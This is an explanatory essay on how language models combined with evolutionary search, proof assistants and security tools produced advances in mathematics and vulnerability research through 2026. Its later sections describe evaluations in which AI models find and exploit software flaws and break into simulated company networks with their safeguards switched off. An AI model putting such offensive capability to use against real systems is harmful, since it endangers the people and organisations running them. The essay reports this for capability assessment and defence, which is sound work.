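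DeepSeek's plans from February 2024 show how hard it was to predict which combination would work. Its paper *DeepSeekMath* already had the update rule, step-by-step solutions and checkable problems, but DeepSeek doubted that reinforcement learning had improved the model's fundamental abilities. The paper's suggestions for future work included tree search and better rewards for individual steps. DeepSeek later tried both without success.

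Jason Rute, a researcher outside OpenAI, wrote on the day o1 was announced that its approach closely resembled methods that already worked for formal theorem proving. His comment appears in the forum discussion *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"* (van Doorn, Topaz and Rute, 2024). Because he was reacting to the result, it is not a dated forecast like those for Go.

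## Language models joined with evolutionary search and proof checkers

The theorem provers that Rute compared to o1 join a language model with a *proof assistant*, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Other systems join a language model with a scoring program, such as one that counts how many bins a packing method uses. While working on a problem, both kinds of system repeat a similar loop in which the model proposes candidates, a verifier checks or scores them, and the next round builds on the best ones. Google DeepMind used versions of this loop in FunSearch, AlphaGeometry, AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve.

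### One round of FunSearch

FunSearch evolves short computer programs. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues tested it on *online bin packing* in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). In this problem, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program must immediately put each one in a bin, using as few bins as possible. Assigning jobs to computers is a similar problem.

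In an invented example, each bin holds 10 units and there are two test sequences of four items. One round has four steps.

1. FunSearch picks two earlier programs from its database, favouring those with high scores. Here, v0 puts each item in the first bin with room, and v1 puts it in the fullest bin with room.
2. It copies both into a prompt, the weaker one first, and adds the heading of an empty function called v2. The language model writes the function. Suppose v2 works like v1 but never leaves a gap of exactly 1 unit in a part-filled bin.
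3. The evaluator runs v2 on the test sequences and counts the bins. It discards any program that crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid packing.
4. FunSearch adds v2 to the database. Because v2 scores well, it is likely to appear in later prompts.

| Program | Bins for 6, 3, 4, 7 | Bins for 5, 7, 3, 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| v0: first bin with room | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| v1: fullest bin with room | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
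| v2: v1 without gaps of 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

On the first sequence, v1 puts the 3 on top of the 6, leaving a useless gap, and then needs new bins for the 4 and the 7. v2 starts a second bin for the 3, so the 4 and the 7 later fill both bins exactly.

FunSearch's database holds several separate populations of programs, called islands. Every four hours, FunSearch ranks the islands by the score of their best program, empties the lower half, and restarts each emptied island with a top program from a surviving one. This keeps the search from getting stuck on one mediocre idea.

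The real experiment started from best fit, the rule in v1. Many of the programs it produced used a strategy like v2's, choosing the fullest bin only when the item fitted very tightly. The table shows how many more bins each rule used than a theoretical minimum.

| Rule | 120-item benchmark (OR1) | Largest benchmark (OR4) | 100,000 simulated items |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 6.42% | 5.23% | 4.00% |
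| Best fit | 5.81% | 4.94% | 3.79% |
| FunSearch | 5.30% | 2.47% | 0.03% |

Researchers had already evolved bin-packing rules without a language model. On generated problems, those rules matched the standard first-fit and best-fit rules, and some that stored information about earlier items beat best fit. Adding a language model therefore seems to have improved the method from roughly matching the standard rules to clearly beating them, although the tests used different problems.

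FunSearch also worked on *cap sets*, which are sets of points with no three on a line, in a grid with three positions along each dimension. In eight dimensions it found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before, but only 4 of 140 runs found it. A team that stopped after 20 runs would have had a 56% chance of missing it. On bin packing, by contrast, every run beat the older rules.

FunSearch also raised the lower bound on how quickly the largest cap sets grow with the number of dimensions, from 2.2180 to 2.2202. This was the largest improvement in 20 years, but it closed only about 0.4% of the gap to the upper bound of 2.756. People noticed a symmetry in one of FunSearch's programs and restricted the search to symmetric solutions, which produced most of the gain.

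The choice of language model mattered surprisingly little. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used a fast model instead of a better one and drew about a million samples from it. FunSearch performed better when people wrote the fixed parts of the program and it evolved only the crucial function. Showing the model two earlier programs also worked better than showing it one.

### AlphaEvolve

DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) applies the same loop to a wider range of programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) says it can evolve code in any programming language once people supply instructions, an example program and an evaluator. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data center scheduling, matrix multiplication and circuit design among its uses. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that researchers have also used it to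 establish new limits on how closely efficient algorithms can approximate solutions to certain problems.

The design doesn't seem to depend on resources that only Google has. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

A good evaluator can be hard to develop. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A list of AlphaEvolve's components would include the evaluator as a single item but leave out that work.

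### AlphaGeometry

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, which joins a language model with a *deduction engine*, a program that applies geometric rules until it can derive nothing new. Many proofs need an extra point that the problem doesn't mention, such as the midpoint of a triangle's base. When the engine can't finish a proof, the language model adds a point and the engine tries again.

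Few human proofs were in a suitable format, so the researchers generated nearly a billion random sets of starting conditions and used the engine to derive what followed from them. This produced 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which used an extra point. They trained the language model on these proofs from scratch.

The test was a set of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for high school students.

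| Method | Solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Deduction engine with older rules | 7 |
| Wu's method, an algebraic technique (previous best) | 10 |
| Engine with added algebra | 14 |
| The same, with GPT-4 suggesting points | 15 |
| The same, with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry without training on the full set of proofs | 21 |

AlphaGeometry isn't purely a combination of existing parts. Its algebra was new and doubled the engine's score to 14 problems before any language model was involved. The language model added 11 more, but hand-written rules would have added 4 of those anyway. GPT-4 added only one in the same role, so the language model's specialised training was essential.

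In April 2024, three months after AlphaGeometry's publication, another team added Wu's method to it and solved 27 of the 30 problems, according to a comment under the forum post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

### AlphaProof

Romera-Paredes and colleagues thought that proofs were outside FunSearch's scope because it was unclear how to score an incomplete proof. AlphaProof scores incomplete proofs with a network that estimates how far they are from completion (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*).

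AlphaProof writes proofs in the proof assistant Lean, using commands called *tactics*. For example, a proof that some prime number is larger than n can begin with a tactic that defines p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. Lean runs the tactic and shows what is left to prove. A network with 3 billion parameters then suggests the next tactics and predicts how many more steps the proof needs. These predictions guide a tree search similar to AlphaZero's. If a tactic splits the goal into two parts, the search has to prove both.

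Training AlphaProof required far more formal problems than people had written, so DeepMind used another language model to translate about a million natural-language problems into 80 million Lean versions. Even inaccurate translations were useful, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statements. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generates variants and trains on them before trying again.

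The table shows results on three sets of contest problems. A TPU is one of Google's AI chips.

| System | High school (miniF2F) | Past IMO problems | University (Putnam) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best before July 2024 | 43.4% | not reported | not reported |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025) | 88.9% | not reported | 5.3% |
| AlphaProof, 2 TPU-minutes per problem | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| AlphaProof, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
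| AlphaProof with variants, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

On past IMO problems, 360 times as much search raised the solve rate by about 10 percentage points, and training on variants of the problems added another 15, using much more compute. But more search couldn't replace training. The final version solved about 30% of these problems with 300 simulations, a rate earlier versions couldn't reach even with vastly more.

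DeepSeek tried tree search on ordinary written reasoning but got no lasting improvement. AlphaProof's success suggests that tree search is much more useful when a verifier can check every step.

HyperTree Proof Search combined a transformer with a proof assistant and an AlphaZero-like search in 2022, before AlphaProof did. It scored 41.0% on miniF2F, compared with 36.6% for an earlier language-model prover, so the combination looked like a modest improvement. AlphaProof added the 80 million translated problems and about 80,000 TPU-days of training, and scored more than twice as high, though on a corrected version of the benchmark.

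In July 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's IMO, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. But experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days, far longer than contestants get.

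### Decades-old components

The other parts of these systems were much older than the language models. Genetic programming, which evolves programs through random changes and selection, developed in the 1980s and became widely known through John Koza's 1992 book. Its users had to design the allowed changes by hand for each kind of problem. A language model trained on human code can suggest sensible changes without this manual design.

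In 2022, Joel Lehman and others at OpenAI used a language model to evolve programs for virtual walking robots. Genetic programming was by then at least thirty years old, but language models that could write useful code had existed for only about a year. FunSearch followed in December 2023.

Proof assistants date from the late 1960s, and geometry provers from 1959. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) dates the first version of Lean to 2013. Experts had used proof assistants to check famous results, such as the four-colour theorem, but the work took them a long time. OpenAI's GPT-f joined a language model with a proof assistant in 2020, about fifty years after the first proof assistants. AlphaProof's IMO result came four years later.

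### Forecasts of a gold medal

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Yudkowsky publicly disagreed in 2021 and early 2022 about whether an AI would win IMO gold by 2025. Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament made predictions about the same milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* reports the tournament's results. *Superforecasters* are people whose earlier forecasts were unusually accurate.

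| Forecaster | Probability of gold by 2025 |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% |
| Christiano | under 8% |
| Domain experts | 8.6% |
| Yudkowsky | over 16% |

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google both announced gold-level results. Christiano had agreed that Yudkowsky would get one "bit" of credit if this happened, for giving it twice the probability, and he later confirmed the result. Even Yudkowsky had committed only to a probability above 16%, so none of the four forecasts in the table made gold more likely than not. Some other people were more optimistic. One commenter on the bet gave 30%, and another mentioned pushing a play-money prediction market down from 58% to 40%.

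Christiano had warned that the bet mainly tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in and that there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. He had also put the chance of a bronze or silver medal at about 20%, so AlphaProof's silver surprised him less than gold would have.

A commenter in the discussion who had served on the jury of another mathematics contest argued that existing algebra programs could probably solve most IMO geometry problems, and that a specialised system might win gold in a favourable year without being able to solve the hardest problems. AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof took roughly this route, but the systems that won gold took a different one.

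### Gold without a proof checker

OpenAI's model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Math Olympiad and scored 35 out of 42. Three former medallists graded each proof. The model had two sessions of four and a half hours, like the human contestants. Willison, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said the model had no tools or internet access and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Wei attributed the result to general methods rather than techniques designed for this task.

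Wei's forecast was far too low. In 2021 he predicted that the best score on MATH, a much easier set of problems, would be 30% by July 2025, according to the post quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*.

The progress was mainly in how general the systems were. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that Google's and OpenAI's models solved the same five IMO problems, none of them harder than problems AI could already solve. But before the IMO, the best general models could solve only two of six problems on a similar American contest, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*. Hubert and colleagues' paper, published in November 2025, still describes the IMO as out of reach for language models.

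AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached roughly this level a year before general models did. They needed hand-translated problems and days of computation, while the general models read the original questions and finished within the contest's time limit. General models soon made the combination with a proof assistant unnecessary, at least for olympiad problems.

### The mathematics results of 2026

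General models were then applied to open research problems. In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten such problems, found by an early version of its model Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that finding all ten solutions cost about $2,000 in tokens. The model wrote Lean versions only after finding the solutions. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the model produced the mathematical arguments and that people helped with the manuscripts and the Lean proofs.

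On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so about 9% led to a published result. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

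*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The paper estimates that each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. That much computing is too little to run the teams of 10,000 agents that worked on earlier problems.

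Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Xena's count that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the main theorem. For a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, the code proves only one of the paper's corollaries.

Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. This is weak evidence that Lean catches such errors, because a single mistake affected all three.

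### Where search and checking still matter

These results are strong evidence that general models no longer need an evolutionary database or a proof assistant to find difficult proofs. Verifiers may still matter, because reasoning models learn from checked answers, so part of the verifier's contribution may now come during training. Agents also run inside some kind of software loop. OpenAI released prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the October results, so outsiders can't tell how much checking went into most of them.

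Some results from late 2025 and 2026 depended on an explicit proof checker. Lean FRO, which develops the proof checker Lean, lists AxiomProver, which solved 8 of 12 problems during the Putnam competition, and Aristotle, a Lean-based system from the company Harmonic. It also lists previously open problems posed by Paul Erdős that people and AI systems solved together, with proofs formalised in Lean.

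AlphaEvolve's work on encryption software in 2026 depended on both search and scoring. A program that runs faster than its predecessor may still not be the fastest possible, so it makes sense to keep generating and measuring variants. But a search for a proof can stop once it finds a correct one. Evolutionary search is therefore likely to remain useful for optimisation, even if general models rarely need it for proofs.

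Lean is now used mainly to check proofs after they are found, rather than during the search. That role may grow as models produce more papers than mathematicians can read. But Lean had a bug that could let false proofs through, and Xena warns that AI-written Lean code needs further tests before anyone relies on it. People also still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Leech and colleagues noted four days after the October release that nobody had yet done this for its formalised results.

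## Language models joined with tools for finding software flaws

A suspected software flaw can be almost as easy to check as a formal proof, because an input that crashes a program shows that something is wrong with it. Researchers have therefore built similar loops for security work, in which a language model suggests where a flaw might be and ordinary tools test the suggestion. The results can help defenders repair software or attackers break into it, so this is the clearest case so far of a combination with a dangerous use.

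### What each part lacked

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone misuse a program, and an *exploit* is a working method of doing so. Finding vulnerabilities and building exploits are separate skills.

*Fuzzing* feeds a program huge numbers of randomly varied inputs and records which ones crash it. Each test takes little computing time and requires no understanding of the program, but random inputs rarely satisfy very specific conditions. If a program continues only when a four-byte field has one particular value, a random guess succeeds once in about 4.3 billion tries. Modern fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new code and vary those further, which helps, but they still miss flaws that depend on an unusual combination of conditions.

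*Program analysis* works from the logic of the code. One form, symbolic execution, treats the input as an unknown and calculates which values would lead down each path. It can solve the four-byte condition immediately, but the number of paths can double at every branch, so 30 branches in a row may produce about a billion paths.

A language model can read code and notice, for example, that two functions make incompatible assumptions. By itself it can't run the program, so it can't tell a real flaw from a plausible mistake.

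Language models and fuzzers largely make up for each other's weaknesses. The model can write inputs that get the fuzzer past a difficult condition, and a crash can confirm a possible flaw the model identified. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) adds that even the model's failed attempts to trigger a flaw are useful to a fuzzer as starting inputs.

### DARPA's two contests

DARPA, the U.S. military's research agency, has run two contests for programs that find and repair flaws without human help. DARPA says the first, the Cyber Grand Challenge, began with over 100 teams and ended in August 2016 with a seven-team final that lasted nearly twelve hours. Each program earned points for protecting its own servers, keeping them running and finding flaws in its opponents' servers, according to Computerworld. A system called Mayhem won, despite being out of action for much of the last part of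 the contest. It then played against human teams and finished last, though it was briefly ahead of some of them.

*ATLANTIS* (2025) recounts that the 2016 systems used techniques such as fuzzing and symbolic execution, two of the three components, on simplified, purpose-built programs. DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025, added language models and moved to real open-source software. The organisers planted flaws in C and Java programs. Most of these flaws were new but inspired by old ones, so that a model couldn't just reproduce an answer from its training data.

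In the final, each of the seven systems ran for about 143 hours with a budget of $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. DARPA (2024) gives the semifinal counts, and DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the rest.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
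| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The counts combine all the teams' discoveries, so a single system would have found fewer. The percentages are shares of all the planted flaws. In the final, the teams patched 80% of the planted flaws they found.

The improvement between the two rounds doesn't show how much the language models contributed, because the teams had another year to develop their systems, newer models were available and the rules had changed. In the semifinal, for instance, a team could submit a patch only for a flaw it had found itself, a requirement that was dropped for the final.

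The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $152 for each successful task, such as finding a flaw or patching one. According to the *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, $82,000 of this went to language models. The other 77% paid for computing, so conventional tools probably still did much of the finding and patching, although a component's cost is a poor measure of its value.

The leading teams also combined the parts in different ways. The winner, Team Atlanta, ran many independent methods at once and shared inputs between them. Trail of Bits, which came second, used fixed workflows and turned to mid-priced models only where conventional tools fell short. Theori came third with a system that gave the models as much autonomy as possible. Two other finalists relied on fuzzing alone to trigger flaws and used language models in a supporting role. Neither a particular design nor a top-priced model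 seems to have been essential.

DARPA then paid the finalists to look for flaws in important open-source software. By March 2026 they had found 83, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

If we date the last component to 2021, when language models first wrote useful code, the working combination took about three years.

### Google's Big Sleep

Google's Big Sleep gave a language model tools for browsing code, running scripts and stepping through a program as it ran. In November 2024 Google announced that Big Sleep had found a memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and that SQLite's developers had fixed it before it reached an official release. Google's researchers then ran a fuzzer for 150 processor-hours without finding the same flaw, but they thought that a fuzzer designed for a specific program would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep.

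### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but released it only to selected organisations, through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software first. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says the model's skill at building exploits was one of the main reasons for the restriction.

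*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested the model. The test scaffold put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and prompted the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to check for suspected flaws and wrote a report. A second copy of the model then checked whether the reported flaw was real and important.

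One flaw it found, in the video-processing library FFmpeg, had been there for 16 years, even though FFmpeg is among the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world. The flaw occurs only under a condition that ordinary videos never meet.

Such discoveries took many attempts. Anthropic ran the scaffold about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD, for a total of just under $20,000. The runs produced one flaw that Anthropic considered the most critical, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the critical flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the total is the useful figure for a forecaster.

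Two months later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence and separated the two skills. It combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The Mythos result counts as a capability jump because even the low end of the interval is above the trend, but it is far too small to be a discontinuity.

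The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free usage, so people were also searching much harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a data-transfer program that other AI tools had already scanned. Those tools may have found most of its flaws. Epoch AI also cites a report by the startup AISLE that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. Recognising a known flaw is presumably easier than finding it in a large program, so this doesn't show that the small models could have replaced Mythos Preview.

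Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos Preview fits the existing trend after accounting for its larger size. In his view, the break in the trend was that developers could make models bigger again.

### Breaking into simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. An attack on one such network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The network had weak security and no defenders, and the model started with access to it.

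AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced in December that two OpenAI models had broken into it without human help. The figures below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
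|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is strong evidence of what the models can do, but it doesn't show that a member of the public could use them to break into a well-defended company.

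The change from no successes to only successes also makes the improvement look more sudden than it was. As with other long agent tasks, a moderate gain in reliability at each step can take a model from almost never finishing to almost always finishing. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on tasks of graded difficulty and reports smaller differences. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges.

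### Better tools or stronger models?

Anthropic's tests changed little besides the model. The company used the same simple scaffold for Mythos Preview as in its earlier searches for flaws, and reran some older tests with the new model.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for known Firefox flaws | 2 | 181 |
| Less severe crashes, from about 7,000 starting points | about 250 to 275 | 595 |
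| Complete takeovers of a program, same test | 0 | 10 |

Opus 4.6 needed several hundred attempts to produce its two Firefox exploits. Mythos Preview was roughly twice as good at causing crashes and far better at exploitation, which matches Epoch AI's conclusion that exploitation improved more clearly than discovery. Anthropic did not train the model specifically for this work and attributes the gain to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

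After the first results, AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the earlier version. The newer version also finished a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely.

The closest thing to a test of the tools alone is Project Naptime, the forerunner of Big Sleep, which Google described in June 2024. It gave existing models a debugger, a code browser and a way to run Python. The top score on one set of small memory-flaw exercises rose from 5% to 100%, and on a harder set from 24% to 76%. Some of this improvement came from allowing the models more attempts.

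Tools therefore seem to have made the largest difference around 2024, when they let models check their guesses. Most of the rise in 2026 came from stronger models that already had the tools. These comparisons can't show that the tools have stopped mattering, because none of them includes a recent model without tools. Mythos Preview still had to run a program to find out whether a suspected flaw was real.

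The distinction may also be getting harder to draw. In the Zero Energy tests, the models built or repaired some of their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. A list of published tools would omit any that a model can write as needed.

### What people predicted

DARPA came closest to naming the combination in advance. In 2023 it launched the AI Cyber Challenge, with a final scheduled for 2025, to test whether language models could help find and repair flaws in real software. But this was a bet on defensive research, and DARPA did not predict when models would be able to attack a network.

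AISI measured the rate of progress by estimating time horizons for security tasks, using an 80% success rate where METR used 50%. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI's estimate of the horizon's doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. Tenfold growth would take about 27 months at the first rate and 16 months at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI presented the trends as descriptions of past progress rather than forecasts, but anyone who had used them as forecasts would have expected these abilities too late.

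The measurements probably also understated what the models could do. AISI used a simple scaffold and limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models over time. Without the limit, recent models succeeded so often that AISI could no longer calculate a time horizon.

Developers were surprised too. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. That was accurate, but within a month Anthropic announced a model whose ability to exploit vulnerabilities was the main concern. After the December result, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected Zero Energy to last much longer.

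| Warning or estimate | Named the combination? | Named a time? |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA's contest, 2023 | Yes, for defence | Only the date of its final |
| AISI, November 2025 | No | A doubling time of 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | No | A doubling time of 4.7 months |
| Five Eyes agencies, June 2026 | No | Within months |
| OpenAI, before releasing GPT-6 Astra | No | The next model |

The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". Martin (2026) notes in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that by early November software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

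OpenAI's warning was more specific because OpenAI already had a model to test. The company's "Critical" threshold covers models that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems. OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. AISI's December result supported that assessment.

Later in November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency's explanation that attackers were combining existing software for testing defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agency described this combination only after attackers had begun to use it. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the tools gave them only what a typical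 attacker could already get.

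## How the cases compare, and how often combinations fail

The table lists ten systems from the seven groups of cases. The choice of last component is debatable in most rows.

| System | Main parts | Last part to arrive | Delay | Gain | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Tree search, deep networks | Deep image networks, 2012 | 2–3 years | 961 Elo points over Crazy Stone | Chess programs use a similar design |
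| AlexNet | Convolutional network, graphics processors, ImageNet | ImageNet, 2009 | 3 years | Error down 9.4 points in a year | Later networks overtook it |
| Transformer | Attention, residual connections, layer normalization | Layer normalization, 2016 | 1 year | 2.4 BLEU over the best single model | Nearly all language models use it |
| RAG | Language model, document search | DPR retriever, 2020 | 1 month | 3 points over the best earlier system | Common, though long contexts replace some uses |
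| PAL | Code-writing model, Python interpreter | Written-reasoning prompts, 2022 | 10 months | 6 points, or 38 with large numbers | Models routinely use tools |
| SWE-agent | Language model, software loop | GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | 6 months | From 3.8% to 12.5% of problems solved | Agents are common, often with simpler scaffolds |
| o1 and DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning, written reasoning, checkable problems | Strong base models, 2024 | Months | 39 to 62 points on a math contest | Standard practice |
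| FunSearch | Language model, evolutionary search | Code-writing models, 2021 | 1–2 years | Excess bins down from 3.79% to 0.03% in the largest test | Useful for optimisation |
| AlphaProof | Language model, proof assistant, tree search | Transformers and AlphaZero's search, 2017 | 5–7 years | From 43% to over 96% on a proof benchmark | General models can do without it |
| DARPA contest systems | Language model, fuzzing, program analysis | Code-writing models, 2021 | 3 years | Nobody isolated it | Defenders and attackers use similar tools |

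In six of the ten cases (AlphaGo, PAL, SWE-agent, the reasoning models, FunSearch and the DARPA systems), the main change before the success was probably that a neural network became good enough at a task earlier networks did badly. AlexNet similarly depended on a bigger dataset and on cheap, convenient graphics processors.

The short delays are less impressive because we know a network was good enough only from the success of a combination that used it. Dating the component to that moment almost guarantees a short delay. Counting from the first neural networks, however good they were, gives much longer delays, such as nearly thirty years for the network in Stockfish.

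Several of the systems also had a weaker predecessor with nearly the same parts, such as AutoGPT for agents and HyperTree Proof Search for AlphaProof. A combination that disappoints at first can therefore produce a breakthrough a few years later.

Six of the ten systems also had an automatic check, such as the rules of Go, a known answer or a crash. Checks help a system learn or search, but they also make progress easier to measure, so the list may be missing breakthroughs that lacked them.

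The cases differ most in what happened afterwards. General models made AlphaProof's design largely unnecessary for olympiad problems, but agents still benefit from their scaffolds. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports that the developer-supplied procedure still changed GPT-5.6 Sol's scores at its highest reasoning setting. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes attempts to train models to match a scaffolded model without the scaffold. Models of the same size always fell short, but larger models, longer written reasoning and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap.

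### Putting gains on one scale

The gains in the table are in Elo points, percentages and bins, so they can't be compared directly. Compute-equivalent gain converts them to a common unit. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) calculates it in four steps.

1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of compute C.
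2. Measure its score again with the new technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose a model trained with 10²³ operations scores 40% on a benchmark, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. With a search engine, the same model scores 47%. Without the search engine, a model would need about five times as much compute (10^0.7) to reach that score, so the gain is 5×.

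Davidson and colleagues give a real example of a verifier for math solutions. Training the verifier on human judgments of each step, instead of only on final answers, raised the score by 8 points. A model with about 200 times the compute scored 20 points higher without this change. The change was therefore equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of about 200^(8/20), or 8.

The result depends heavily on the slope of the curve. If each tenfold increase in compute added only 1 point, the search engine's 7 points would equal a ten-million-fold increase in compute. That would mainly show that extra training hardly helps on this benchmark. If no plain model can do a task, as with many agent tasks, the gain has no meaningful numerical value.

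### The 2023 survey

Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques for improving a language model after its main training and sorted them into five kinds. The table gives one example of each.

| Kind | Example | Gain | One-time cost, as share of training | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20× on some tests, none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Step-by-step reasoning | About 9× on some tests | None | 10× |
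| Scaffolding | An agent that searches over possible actions | Over 10× on coding | None | 80× |
| Choosing among solutions | A verifier picks the best of 100 | Over 26× on math | 0.05% | 200× |
| Better data | Carefully cleaned math and science text | 5× to over 67× | 10% | Unchanged |

According to Epoch AI's summary of the paper, the techniques typically improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, for less than 1% of the model's training cost. That figure covers only one-time training, and some of the techniques also add a large cost each time someone uses the model.

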